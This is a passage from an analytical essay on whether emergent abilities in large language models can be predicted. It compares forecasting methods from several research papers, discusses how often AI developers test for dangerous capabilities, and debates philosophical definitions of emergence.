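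In a stronger part of the reply, Wei says that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its training compute, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. If so, gaps between models can't be the whole explanation, because developers rarely space models more closely than that. But Wei names no behaviour that is this unpredictable, and the comparison is between loss and task performance, which are different things to predict.

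Most published curves can't be used to test this claim. PaLM's sizes are too far apart, and so are GPT-3's two largest. GPT-3's step from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters comes close to a suitable test, because the larger model took 1.9 times as much compute to train. But whether the straight-line forecast for addition failed at that step depends on how large an error is acceptable. For a model to go from near-total failure to near-total success when compute doubles, the transition width would have to be below 2, much narrower than the example curve's. Such abilities may exist, but finding them would require model families with sizes spaced at least as closely as LaMDA's.

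### How often developers test for dangerous abilities

Companies that test their models for dangerous abilities also have to decide how far apart to space their tests. Google and Anthropic originally based the spacing on effective compute, which counts algorithmic improvements as additional training compute. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment if a model's results on relevant automated tests had improved as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them, or if six months of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated.

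These intervals are smaller when measured in model size. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the rule that compute grows with the square of the parameter count when developers lengthen training in proportion to size, since the square root of 6 is about 2.4. If the example curve described a dangerous ability in models trained this way, scores could at worst rise from 24% to 76% between consecutive tests a factor of six apart, or from 29% to 71% at Anthropic's factor of four. An ability with a transition width below 4 in effective compute could go from under 10% to over 90% between two tests at either interval.

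A fixed multiple therefore relies on an assumption about how sharply dangerous abilities will emerge. Anthropic allowed for that assumption being wrong. If a model turned out to be just below a danger threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were in place.

Both companies also wanted a safety buffer, which depends on prediction. Google planned warning tests that a model would pass while it was still at least a factor of six in effective compute below a dangerous level. Designing such tests requires knowing roughly where that level lies before any model reaches it. Anthropic's original policy also included a sixfold buffer. In an October 2024 entry on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer. Its techniques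 couldn't give confident predictions, so the company relied on observations and rough estimates instead.

Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This reasoning is sound for gradual abilities, because regular testing can catch their early signs without a forecast, but it wouldn't protect against an ability that appears sharply. More frequent testing can also be rushed, and rushed tests might miss some of what a model can do. To avoid this, the company extended the maximum time between assessments from three months to six in the same update.

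Later versions of these policies use other triggers. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses later versions of the model if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgment that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

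When reports come at fixed times, the spacing between them in effective compute depends on how fast AI is progressing. In an example from Anthropic, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 1.7 to 3 in three to six months, a finer spacing than the old factor of four. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, or by a factor of 3 to 9 in three to six months. The separate analyses could fill some of those gaps if Anthropic recognizes in time that a model has become significantly more capable or dangerous.

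## How the verdict depends on the forecasting method

Two forecasters with the same scores from the same models can reach opposite verdicts, because each has to assume what kind of curve the scores lie on. Suppose a developer has measured the example curve exactly at 1 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, where the scores are 0.012% and 0.25%, and wants to forecast the score at 100 billion. The developer could use any of the following formulas, where N is the number of parameters, y is the score as a fraction of 1, and a, b and c are numbers to adjust until the formula fits:

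- a straight line, y = a + b log N;
- an exponential form, y = exp(−cN^−a), which exact match follows if the loss on every token obeys the same power law;
- a logistic curve, y = 1/(1 + exp(−a − b log N)).

Each formula has two adjustable numbers, so it can fit both scores exactly. The model sizes, 1 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, differ by a factor of 3.2, and the target is three more steps of that factor away. The straight line adds about 0.24 percentage points per step and ends near 1%. Under the exponential form, −ln y shrinks by a third at each step, from 9 to 6 and then to 1.78 at the target, which corresponds to a score of 17%. Under the logistic curve, ln(y/(1 − y)) rises by 3 at each step, from −9 to −6 and then to 3 at the target, which corresponds to 95%.

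| Formula | Forecast at 10 billion | Forecast at 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5% | 1% |
| Exponential form | 1.8% | 17% |
| Logistic curve | 4.7% | 95% |

The logistic forecast matches the true score of 95% only because the example curve is itself logistic. Had the curve been exponential, the same two scores would have led to 17%, and the logistic forecast would have been 78 points too high. Forecasts can also differ between S-curves, since one that levels off at 50% passes through both scores too but gives 49%. If errors of up to 20 points are acceptable, the score at 100 billion parameters is predictable with only one of these formulas.

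A third model with 10 billion parameters would help distinguish the formulas, which already disagree at that size. Its score of 4.7% would rule out the straight line and the exponential form if the test is large enough to distinguish 4.7% from 1.8%. A forecaster who kept both formulas anyway and refitted them to the two largest models would get 14% from the straight line and 46% from the exponential form.

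In practice, on a test with 100 questions, there is a 77% chance that the models with 1 billion and 3.2 billion parameters both score zero. The straight line then predicts zero at every size, and the developer can't fit the other formulas because they never give a score of exactly zero. Small measurement errors can also change the forecast. If the developer measured the smaller model's score at twice its true value, the logistic forecast would fall from 95% to 72%.

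### Forecasting from rare successes

The developer would need about 24,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success from the model with 1 billion parameters. Few benchmarks have that many questions, but a model can attempt the same question many times. Hu and colleagues measured success rates of around 1 in 100,000 this way. They used such rates from models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion.

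The reference law is the exponential form, which assumes that a sufficiently good model could bring the loss on the correct answer down to zero. Under this law, log(−log y) is linear in log N, so a forecaster can fit a line to small models and extend it to larger ones.

Hu and colleagues trained one series of models on code and another on a mixture of code and general text. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and on two BIG-bench tasks, one about dates and one about guessing films from emojis. For each test, they made one forecast from the average success rate and another by fitting each question separately. Fitting questions separately makes sense because a small model may already solve the easy questions reliably while failing almost every attempt at the hard ones, so the average need not follow the law even if each question does. Where the small models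 had too few successes to fit, the researchers estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer.

| Test and training data | Actual score | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

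Hu and colleagues emphasize the forecast of 5.987%, which is off by only 0.05% of the actual score and is the most accurate of eight forecasts. Forecasting the emoji task question by question gave an error of 19%, more than twice the error of the simpler forecast from the average. These errors are relative, which is the right way to test the law because all the scores are so low. If errors of up to 6 percentage points were acceptable, predicting 0% every time would also have succeeded on all four tests.

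The forecasts also cover only a modest increase in scale, to a target model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the data and roughly 2.6 times as much training compute. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small improvements that repeated sampling is meant to detect.

Success rates estimated from only a few successes are imprecise. If a model first solves a question on its 1,000th attempt, a 90% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 330. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but a forecaster who fits each question separately can't do that.

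### Accelerated emergence

On some tasks, repeated sampling revealed steady improvement that didn't follow the reference law. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence and define it through the quantity

F(N) = log(−log y)

If F is a straight line when plotted against log N, the task follows the reference law. An upward bend means improvement is slowing down relative to the law, and a downward bend, called accelerated emergence, means it is speeding up.

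The example curve has such a bend. As parameters increase from 1 billion to 32 billion in three steps of about 3.2-fold each, −ln y falls from 9 to 6, then to 3.05 and then to 0.69. These are drops of a third, about half and more than three quarters, whereas the exponential form requires the same proportional drop at each step. This is why that form predicted only 17% at 100 billion parameters. A smooth curve can therefore count as accelerated emergence, depending on the law chosen for comparison. If the logistic curve were the reference, the example would not be unusual.

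Hu and colleagues found accelerated emergence in five of eight BIG-bench tasks where the examples in the prompt follow a deliberately unnatural pattern. The other three tasks were too hard for the smallest models, which never succeeded in 100,000 attempts at a question. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shape of each curve is uncertain.

Hu and colleagues proved that requiring several steps of reasoning can't produce accelerated emergence if the success rate of each step follows the reference law. Researchers had often suggested this requirement as the reason abilities emerge. The chance of getting every step right is the product of the chances for each step, so the values of −log y add up. As models grow, the steps that improve quickly soon contribute almost nothing to the sum, and the step that improves most slowly accounts for most of it. Progress therefore slows down relative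 to the law.

The opposite happens if a model can solve a task in several ways and uses whichever works best. Suppose a large model has two circuits (parts of the network that each carry out some procedure), one that starts well but improves slowly and another that starts badly but improves quickly. Performance follows the slow circuit at first and then the fast one, so improvement speeds up. A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better than the reference law did, but this is weak support because the curve has four adjustable numbers instead of two and Hu and colleagues didn't look for the circuits inside the models.

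If this explanation is right, a forecaster who sees only the early part of the curve is measuring the wrong circuit. More attempts per question would measure the slow circuit more precisely but wouldn't show when the fast one will take over. Hu and colleagues fitted these curves after testing all their models, and say they are still far from predicting performance on such tasks.

### Learning from other models and tasks

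A forecaster can also use results from other model families and tasks, which may already show the rise. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, covering 51 models from six families. Each record contains the model's family and size, the task, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and the score. They trained a small neural network to predict the score from the rest of the record and tested it on held-out records.

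Ye and colleagues report their results mainly as R², the share of the variation in the hidden scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average score. When records were hidden at random, R² was 0.94 for tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent and 0.95 for the rest. The supposedly unpredictable tasks were therefore only slightly harder to predict with this forecaster.

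Some versions of a task called modified arithmetic were among the five most predictable tasks, although BIG-bench's creators had marked the task as high in breakthroughness. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data already included the jump in similar records. For instance, the data might include a model's scores with one and with three solved examples, leaving the network to fill in the score with two. Forecasting the jump therefore requires earlier data on a nearly identical one.

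Sharpness may also partly explain the high R². When a task's scores are either near zero or high, they vary a lot, so a predictor that tells the two groups apart explains most of the variation even if it misses individual scores by several points. On a task where every model scores about the same, errors of the same size could push R² below zero. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this makes R² an imperfect way to compare tasks.

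The network's predictions were less accurate when its training records were less similar to the ones it had to predict. In the hardest of their main tests, Ye and colleagues hid all results for certain combinations of families and tasks, so the training data included those families and tasks but never paired them. R² fell to 0.86. Part of this remaining accuracy came from predicting which tasks are easy and which are hard. Within single tasks, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.62, down from 0.82 when results were hidden at random.

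Ye and colleagues describe these tests as mainly interpolation, because the network had seen every family, size and task in some other combination. They also tried hiding the results of a family's largest model on all tasks, which is much closer to the question about emergence.

| Hidden records | R² | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 0.95 | 5 |
| Combinations of families and tasks | 0.86 | 8 |
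| The largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13 |
| The largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27 |

For PaLM, the predictions were barely better than always guessing the average score. Including a tenth of PaLM's results in the network's training data raised R² to 0.68, so the network had lacked information about PaLM itself. With the same records and the same type of predictor, BIG-bench scores can look highly predictable or almost unpredictable, depending on which records are held out of training.

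Ruan and colleagues also learned from many model families, but they replaced training compute with a measure of what each model can already do. They collected the scores of 77 models on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted averages of the scores that best capture how the models differ. Three such averages captured about 97% of the differences, and the most important one, which roughly measures general ability, captured nearly 80%. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on these measures, the forecast of its accuracy on a new task is usually

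accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃)))

To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models, none of which used more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and then forecast the scores of 30 stronger ones. Llama 3 70B, the largest of the stronger models whose training compute is known, used 75 times as much as that limit. The four main tasks were ones that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Forecasting the two arithmetic tasks would have been trivial because so many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect at them, so the researchers cut the compute limit for those tasks to a quarter.

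The ability measures predicted the rise well on all four tasks, while training compute predicted it poorly. Ruan and colleagues think this is because some model families get much more ability out of the same compute than others. When they repeated the comparison with different limits on which models to include, the ability measures had the smaller overall error in seven of eight setups. Both sets of forecasts used S-curves and the same models, so the difference comes from the choice of scale measure.

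Ruan and colleagues' method needs the target model's own benchmark scores, so it works only after the model has been trained. It can predict how well a model will unscramble words from its scores on eight other tests, which is useful when testing is expensive. To forecast an untrained model, one would first have to predict its benchmark scores from compute. The method's ability measures do rise steadily with the logarithm of compute within a model family, but using that trend again means extrapolating from a handful of models, and Ruan and colleagues say that their method doesn't carry over directly to decisions about pretraining.

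The researchers took an unusual precaution against fitting the formula to known results by publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checking them that September against 20 models released in the meantime, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up well for the four emergent tasks but were somewhat off for a set of mathematics word problems. This is good evidence that new models lie on the same curves as old ones, but weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen the rise in performance, because stronger models had already shown it by May 2024.

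### Fine-tuning to bring the threshold forward

All these methods need some model that already has a measurable amount of the ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case in which every available model is at chance. They found that performance starts to rise in weaker models with fine-tuning on the task than with prompting alone, and that more fine-tuning examples lower this threshold further. A forecaster can therefore measure the threshold at several amounts of fine-tuning and extrapolate to no fine-tuning.

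Like Du and colleagues, they use the model's overall loss L as the measure of scale. They describe performance with a hinge:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which performance starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises from there. The threshold E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Once k, α and C are fitted, D is set to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt, and the formula gives the threshold for a model that has not been fine-tuned.

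Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the model with 3 billion parameters, which were at or near chance, and compared the forecasts with the thresholds they found when they included the 7- and 13-billion models. The tests were MMLU, mathematics word problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, which was the limit they had set for success. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.)

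Snell and colleagues then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The earliest successful forecasts used models with 4.3 times less compute than the level at which the ability appeared on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. One GSM8K forecast narrowly failed even though another with less data had succeeded. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute, as Snell and colleagues point out, but they concerned abilities that the smaller models already had.

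An error of 0.1 nats in the loss can mean a large error in model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues used the Llama 2 models to forecast when performance would start to rise on APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. The formulas put the threshold 0.15 nats below the largest model's loss, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, 4.6 times that model's size. Snell and colleagues give a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats would probably mean misjudging the required parameter count by a factor of two or more.

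Snell and colleagues also chose some details of the method when they already knew the four thresholds. They compared several versions of the formula for E by how well each predicted these thresholds, and the version above generally did best. The final fit excluded data from the larger models, but those models may have influenced the choice of formula.

These results still count against the claim that flat scores make an ability unforeseeable. The 3-billion-parameter model's ordinary scores didn't indicate where MMLU performance would start to rise, but its scores after fine-tuning did. Unlike the other forecasts, though, Snell and colleagues' forecast estimates where the rise begins, not how high the score will be afterwards. A policymaker could use it to decide when to start testing, but a company deciding whether a model will be good enough to sell would also need to predict the later score.

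### Why benchmark scores are still hard to forecast

Loss is predictable, but forecasters need repeated sampling, dozens of model families or hundreds of fine-tuning runs to predict a test score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of this difficulty to the wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. A model gets a question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than the others, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

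Suppose a small model answering a multiple-choice question gives a probability of 4% to the correct option and 2% to each of the three wrong options, with the rest going to other text. It gets the question right because the correct option is the most probable of the four. A larger model gives 8% to the correct option, 10% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other two. The correct option has become twice as probable, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong. In both models, the correct option has 40% of the four options' combined probability.

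The researchers followed this process on 12 benchmarks with five model families. For each question, they measured the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the correct option's probability. When the score was the correct option's share of the total probability of the listed options, only 40% did. The percentage was even lower for accuracy, and the other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

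The Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA's results in the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, but it hardly improved the forecasts here. It also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and it correlates with compute about as weakly as the correct option's share of the probability does. A metric can therefore make a curve less sharp without making it easier to forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain why forecasting is difficult but don't test any forecasts. They suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question, since these probabilities tend to rise with compute, as the probability of the correct option does. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and the study leaves open whether anyone can extrapolate these probabilities accurately.

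In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had fitted formulas relating loss to test scores. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or suddenly began to rise rapidly.

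The 61% reported by Lourie and colleagues is the share of tasks that one kind of formula fails to fit, not the share that are unpredictable. They counted S-shaped curves as failures because these are hard to extrapolate, but Ruan and colleagues forecast several tasks with such curves. However, a better formula is unlikely to make a noisy task with no trend predictable.

Details of the experiment can also change the verdict on the same task. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean trend in another study, which gave the models more answer options and differed in other ways. The second study appeared to show no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

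Even the text used to measure loss can change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two different collections of web text on a conversational question-answering test. One collection seemed to produce better scores at a given loss when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but the other did when they measured it on code. They conclude that researchers have to check whether a scaling law holds in their own setting, although better methods may make the laws more reliable.

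*Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) supports a similarly mixed verdict. It concludes that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity of test scores but can't eliminate it. It also finds that models with the same loss have about the same abilities as long as the training data stay the same, even if the models differ in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. This fits the results from Lourie and colleagues, whose reversal came from comparing models with different training data. Forecasters can use this relationship between loss and ability, but they can't infer from it what models will be able to do at a loss that none has reached yet.

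### Which successes were forecasts

The successful predictions were made under different conditions. The table distinguishes forecasts made before anyone knew the result, backtests in which the researchers left known results out of the data, and interpolation among results the forecaster had already seen. It also shows how much larger the target model was than the largest relevant model in the data.

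| Test | Kind | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, random records | Interpolation | None | R² of 0.95 |
| Ye and colleagues, largest PaLM model | Backtest | 8.7 times the parameters | R² of 0.15 |
| Hu and colleagues, four tests | Backtest | 1.6 times the parameters | Errors of 0.05% to 19% by question |
| Ruan and colleagues, 30 stronger models | Backtest using the targets' benchmark scores | Up to 75 times the compute | Close on the four main emergent tasks |
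| Ruan and colleagues, 20 later models | Forecast using the targets' benchmark scores | Not comparable | Mostly close |
| Snell and colleagues, four tests | Backtest of the threshold | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Within 0.1 nats |
| Snell and colleagues, APPS | Forecast of the threshold | 4.6 times the parameters | Untested |

Hu and colleagues say they can make their coding forecast before training of the larger model starts, and nothing in the method prevents this. But they published the forecast together with the result and a less accurate forecast from the average, so it is safer to treat it as a backtest. Backtests are still useful because a method that fails one, as the network from Ye and colleagues did with PaLM, is unlikely to do better on a model that doesn't exist yet.

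Researchers both registered in advance and later checked only the table's forecasts for the 20 new models, and those forecasts relied on the models' results on other tests. The APPS forecast needs no information about the target model, but probably nobody will ever check it, because it applies to a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2. Meta's later model with 405 billion parameters falls within the forecast range, but Meta trained it on different data, and far more of it, so its APPS score can't show whether the forecast was right.

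## Is emergence relative to the observer?

Suppose Ann and Ben both know that GPT-3 scores 0.9% on three-digit addition at 6.7 billion parameters and 8.4% at 13 billion, and they want to forecast its score at 175 billion. Both plot parameters on a logarithmic axis and accept errors of up to 20 percentage points. Ann extends a straight line and predicts 38%, while Ben extends a logistic curve and predicts 99.9%. The actual score is 80.4%, so Ann misses by about 43 points and Ben by just under 20. If an ability must be unpredictable to be emergent, GPT-3's addition seems to be emergent for Ann but not for Ben.

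The general argument goes like this:

1. An ability is emergent only if it is unpredictable.
2. Whether an ability is unpredictable depends on the forecaster's data and method.
3. Therefore, the same ability can be emergent for one observer and not for another, and it can stop being emergent when forecasting methods improve.

Unpredictability almost certainly depends on data and method. Ann and Ben differ only in their choice of curve, and on tasks where training compute gave poor forecasts, Ruan and colleagues got good ones from benchmark scores. But it doesn't yet follow that emergence is relative to the observer. Whether someone can see a star depends on their telescope, but a star that no possible telescope could show is invisible to everyone. Similarly, we could define an emergent ability as one that no forecaster can predict, or as one that one standard forecaster can't. The argument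 works only if "unpredictable" means unpredictable for whoever is making the forecast.

### Must an emergent ability be unpredictable?

Whether emergent abilities must be unpredictable depends on how "emergent" is defined. Rogers and Luccioni, in *Position* (2023), found at least four uses of the word in research on language models. One, from Schaeffer and colleagues, combines sharpness and unpredictability. Another covers anything a model learns from its training data, for which Rogers and Luccioni suggest the plainer term "learned properties". They also formulate a definition under which a property can be emergent even if developers explicitly trained the model for it, as long as they didn't know they had. This would make emergence relative to what the developers know, even if nobody made a forecast. If the developers searched the training data and found thousands of addition problems,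 addition would stop being emergent, although the model hadn't changed.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, rejects the claim. Learning is predictable if someone can identify in advance a measure that improves smoothly before an ability appears, but according to the review, the ability may still be emergent.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) use a definition of emergence that doesn't require unpredictability, and then try to predict emergence. They trained transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and with rules about which words go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. Performance on several narrow tasks started to improve suddenly around the points where the models learned the grammar and the word rules. The researchers then predicted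 how the point of emergence would shift when they changed the structure of the data. They based their predictions on percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters in a network suddenly join up as links are added.

Those who require unpredictability have to explain how emergence differs from surprise. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reports that Joshua Kimrey raised this problem in the public discussion of the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, asking how one can tell an emergent ability from behaviour that is merely surprising. One can't if "emergent" just means defying someone's expectations. Wei and colleagues would presumably point to the shape of the performance curve, but that is sharpness, which doesn't depend on anyone's expectations.

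### If only large models existed

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík imagines that we had only ever used models large enough to have all the abilities in question. We would never have seen a small model fail, so we could not have defined emergent abilities by comparing small models with large ones. The abilities would still have arisen and would still have causes.

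Suppose OpenAI had trained only the largest GPT-3 model. It would have the same parameters and would still get 80.4% of the additions right. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained the same way, would still have scored about 0.9% if anyone had built it. Similarly, steam on a planet that has never been colder than 200 °C would condense at 100 °C if someone cooled it at normal pressure. Without the smaller models, we would not know about the sharp rise and would label the ability differently, but the rise would still be a fact about what the training recipe produces at different sizes. We would also lack the scores needed to make Ann's forecast, but a line through those two scores would still lead to 38%.

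The thought experiment does expose a problem with the one-line definition from Wei and colleagues, which compares smaller models with larger ones. If no smaller models exist, no smaller model has the ability, so a literal reader could call everything the large model does emergent. The definition makes more sense if "smaller models" includes models that could be trained but haven't been. Their training method then has to be specified too, because recent models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are nearly perfect at simple addition, while GPT-3 models of that size were not.

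Havlík calls definitions based on scale "too phenomenological" because they ignore what happens inside the network. On this view, a network's abilities are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and can't be derived from the behaviour of its neurons. But then the smallest GPT-3 model's ability to answer 7% of trivia questions is emergent too, since no single neuron answers trivia questions. This may be a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't distinguish abilities that appear suddenly from those that improve gradually.

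### The best possible forecaster

We could stop emergence from being relative to the observer by calling an ability emergent only if even the best possible forecaster, with all the data from smaller models, couldn't predict it. Ann's failure to predict an ability would then not make it emergent, because Ben did better with his forecast.

This definition needs a limit on the size of the smaller models, because the score of a model with 174 billion parameters would probably be an excellent forecast of the score of one with 175 billion. We would also have to decide whether "all the data" means only scores on the task or also includes near misses, the models' internal workings and the results of fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to forecast thresholds that ordinary scores didn't reveal.

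The definition also needs to limit which methods count. The rule "always predict 80.4%" predicts GPT-3's addition score perfectly, so if every rule counts as a method, no ability is unpredictable. Requiring a method to work on many tasks would exclude this rule, but a forecaster with the training code, the data and unlimited computing power could still train the large model and measure its score.

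To rule this out, we could borrow an idea from the philosopher Mark Bedau, whom Havlík discusses. Bedau calls a state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it only by simulating the system. This is a "purely formal notion" because it concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone knows them. Havlík suggests something similar might be true of neural networks. If so, their abilities would be unpredictable in a sense that doesn't depend on any observer.

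However, applying Bedau's idea to a language model would require a proof that no shortcut exists. Taken strictly, the idea would also count a large model's loss as emergent, because probably nobody can derive it to ten decimal places without training the model. Yet loss is the standard example of something predictable. Scaling laws count as a shortcut only because we accept a small error, so even a definition based on the best possible forecaster has to state a margin of error.

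*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explicitly includes computing power in its definition of emergence. Its example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly change state according to a simple rule. Two observers may find a single step equally simple. To predict the row many steps later, an observer with plenty of computing power can apply the rule repeatedly, while one with less has to learn about larger patterns. Under this definition, the system is emergent if the weaker observer has to learn increasingly more structure than the stronger one. Emergence is then relative to two computing budgets, but anyone who uses the same budgets should reach the same conclusion. The definition applies to patterns in data rather than to abilities that appear with scale, although one could limit a forecaster's computing power in the same way.

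Even the best forecaster couldn't predict differences between training runs that are due to chance, such as Zhao and colleagues' finding that some runs succeeded and others failed. If most runs at a given model size succeed, the best single forecast is success, which is wrong only for the runs that fail. The ability would then be unpredictable only in the runs where it is missing, which is absurd for a definition of emergent abilities. Forecasting the share of successful runs would avoid this problem, but emergence would then be a property of the training recipe rather than of any particular model.

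### A standard forecaster

A more practical solution is to agree on one forecaster, just as chemists quote boiling points at an agreed pressure. O'Brien and colleagues come close by treating large deviations from a straight line as a stand-in for unpredictable growth. But they fit the line to the largest model's score too, so their test measures how straight the curve is. A standard forecaster would have to use only the smaller models' scores.

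Many verdicts would depend on the choice of standard. With a 20-point margin, GPT-3's addition score is unpredictable using Ann's straight line but predictable using Ben's logistic curve. With a 10-point margin, both methods miss the addition score. Both succeed on the trivia test TriviaQA, where the straight line predicts 80.6%, the logistic curve predicts 77.5%, and the actual score is 71.2%. A 10-point standard would therefore match Wei and colleagues' verdicts on both tasks with either curve. This is encouraging, but two tasks are very few, and I chose the margin after seeing the results, as anyone setting a standard today could.

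A standard would also have to specify how far a forecast must extrapolate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* cites a suggestion by Stumpf and Porter that a power law is scientifically useful only if it extrapolates over at least two orders of magnitude. The task-specific forecasts discussed in the review went only twice as far as their data. The forecasts by Hu and colleagues and by Snell and colleagues went less than five times as far. Under a hundredfold standard, none of these forecasts would show that an ability is predictable.

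Any standard will look outdated once better methods appear. Replacing it would change some verdicts, but the old verdicts remain true if researchers state the standard they used for each one.

### Keeping only sharpness

We could also drop unpredictability from the definition, as *Agentic Large Language Models* does, and call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly. Whether an ability is emergent would then no longer depend on who is forecasting, but it would still depend on the choice of metric, axis and model sizes.

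Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on the cutoff for sharpness. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent if its breakthroughness was above 100. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* considers this too strict and argues that values between 20 and 100 might also qualify. It gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their breakthroughness is only 8.5, although the last score jumps 70 points.

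Whether an ability counts as emergent can then depend on which model sizes are tested. The example curve's breakthroughness ranged from 2 to 162 depending on the sizes developers tested, so with a cutoff of 100, the same ability would be emergent only for those who trained the most models. Developers would still not all agree with a cutoff of 20.

### Surprise and measurement

Sharpness depends on the choice of metric, axes and model sizes, which is different from depending on what an observer knows. Similarly, the measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the bays, but anyone who measures the same coast with a one-kilometre ruler should get about the same result. Two people who disagree about sharpness can compare their choices and repeat each other's calculations.

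A finding of unpredictability can be just as repeatable if the forecaster states the data and the method. Anyone can draw Ann's line and get 38%, even someone who already knows the true score, and neither Ben's success nor any future method will change that. But people who call an ability unpredictable without naming a method usually mean that the best methods known at the time can't predict it, which can change as methods improve.

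Surprise, on the other hand, depends on the person and can't be repeated, since someone who has learned that GPT-3 scores 80.4% can't be surprised by it again. Earlier accounts of emergence as relative include both kinds of dependence. In the 1940s, philosophers of science argued that a property is emergent only relative to a theory and to stated information about a system's parts. For example, a chemist can't predict from a list of the elements in lactic acid from muscle that a solution of it rotates polarized light, but can predict this from the arrangement of the atoms and the right law. In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, made the observer's surprise a condition. Under their test, a system's overall behaviour is emergent if an observer who knows its local rules still finds the link between them non-obvious. They thought simulated flocks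 of birds had passed in 1987 but arguably no longer did, because computer graphics had made them familiar. Ronald and Sipper (2001) stress that the test depends on how hard the link is to grasp, since people are easily surprised at first. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) still builds its approach around an observer.

Ronald and colleagues also suggest that researchers who define emergence as a deviation from expectations should write down those expectations beforehand, so that others can check them against the results. This would show when a researcher had no definite expectation, in which case a surprising score isn't evidence that a forecast failed.

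### Four proposals

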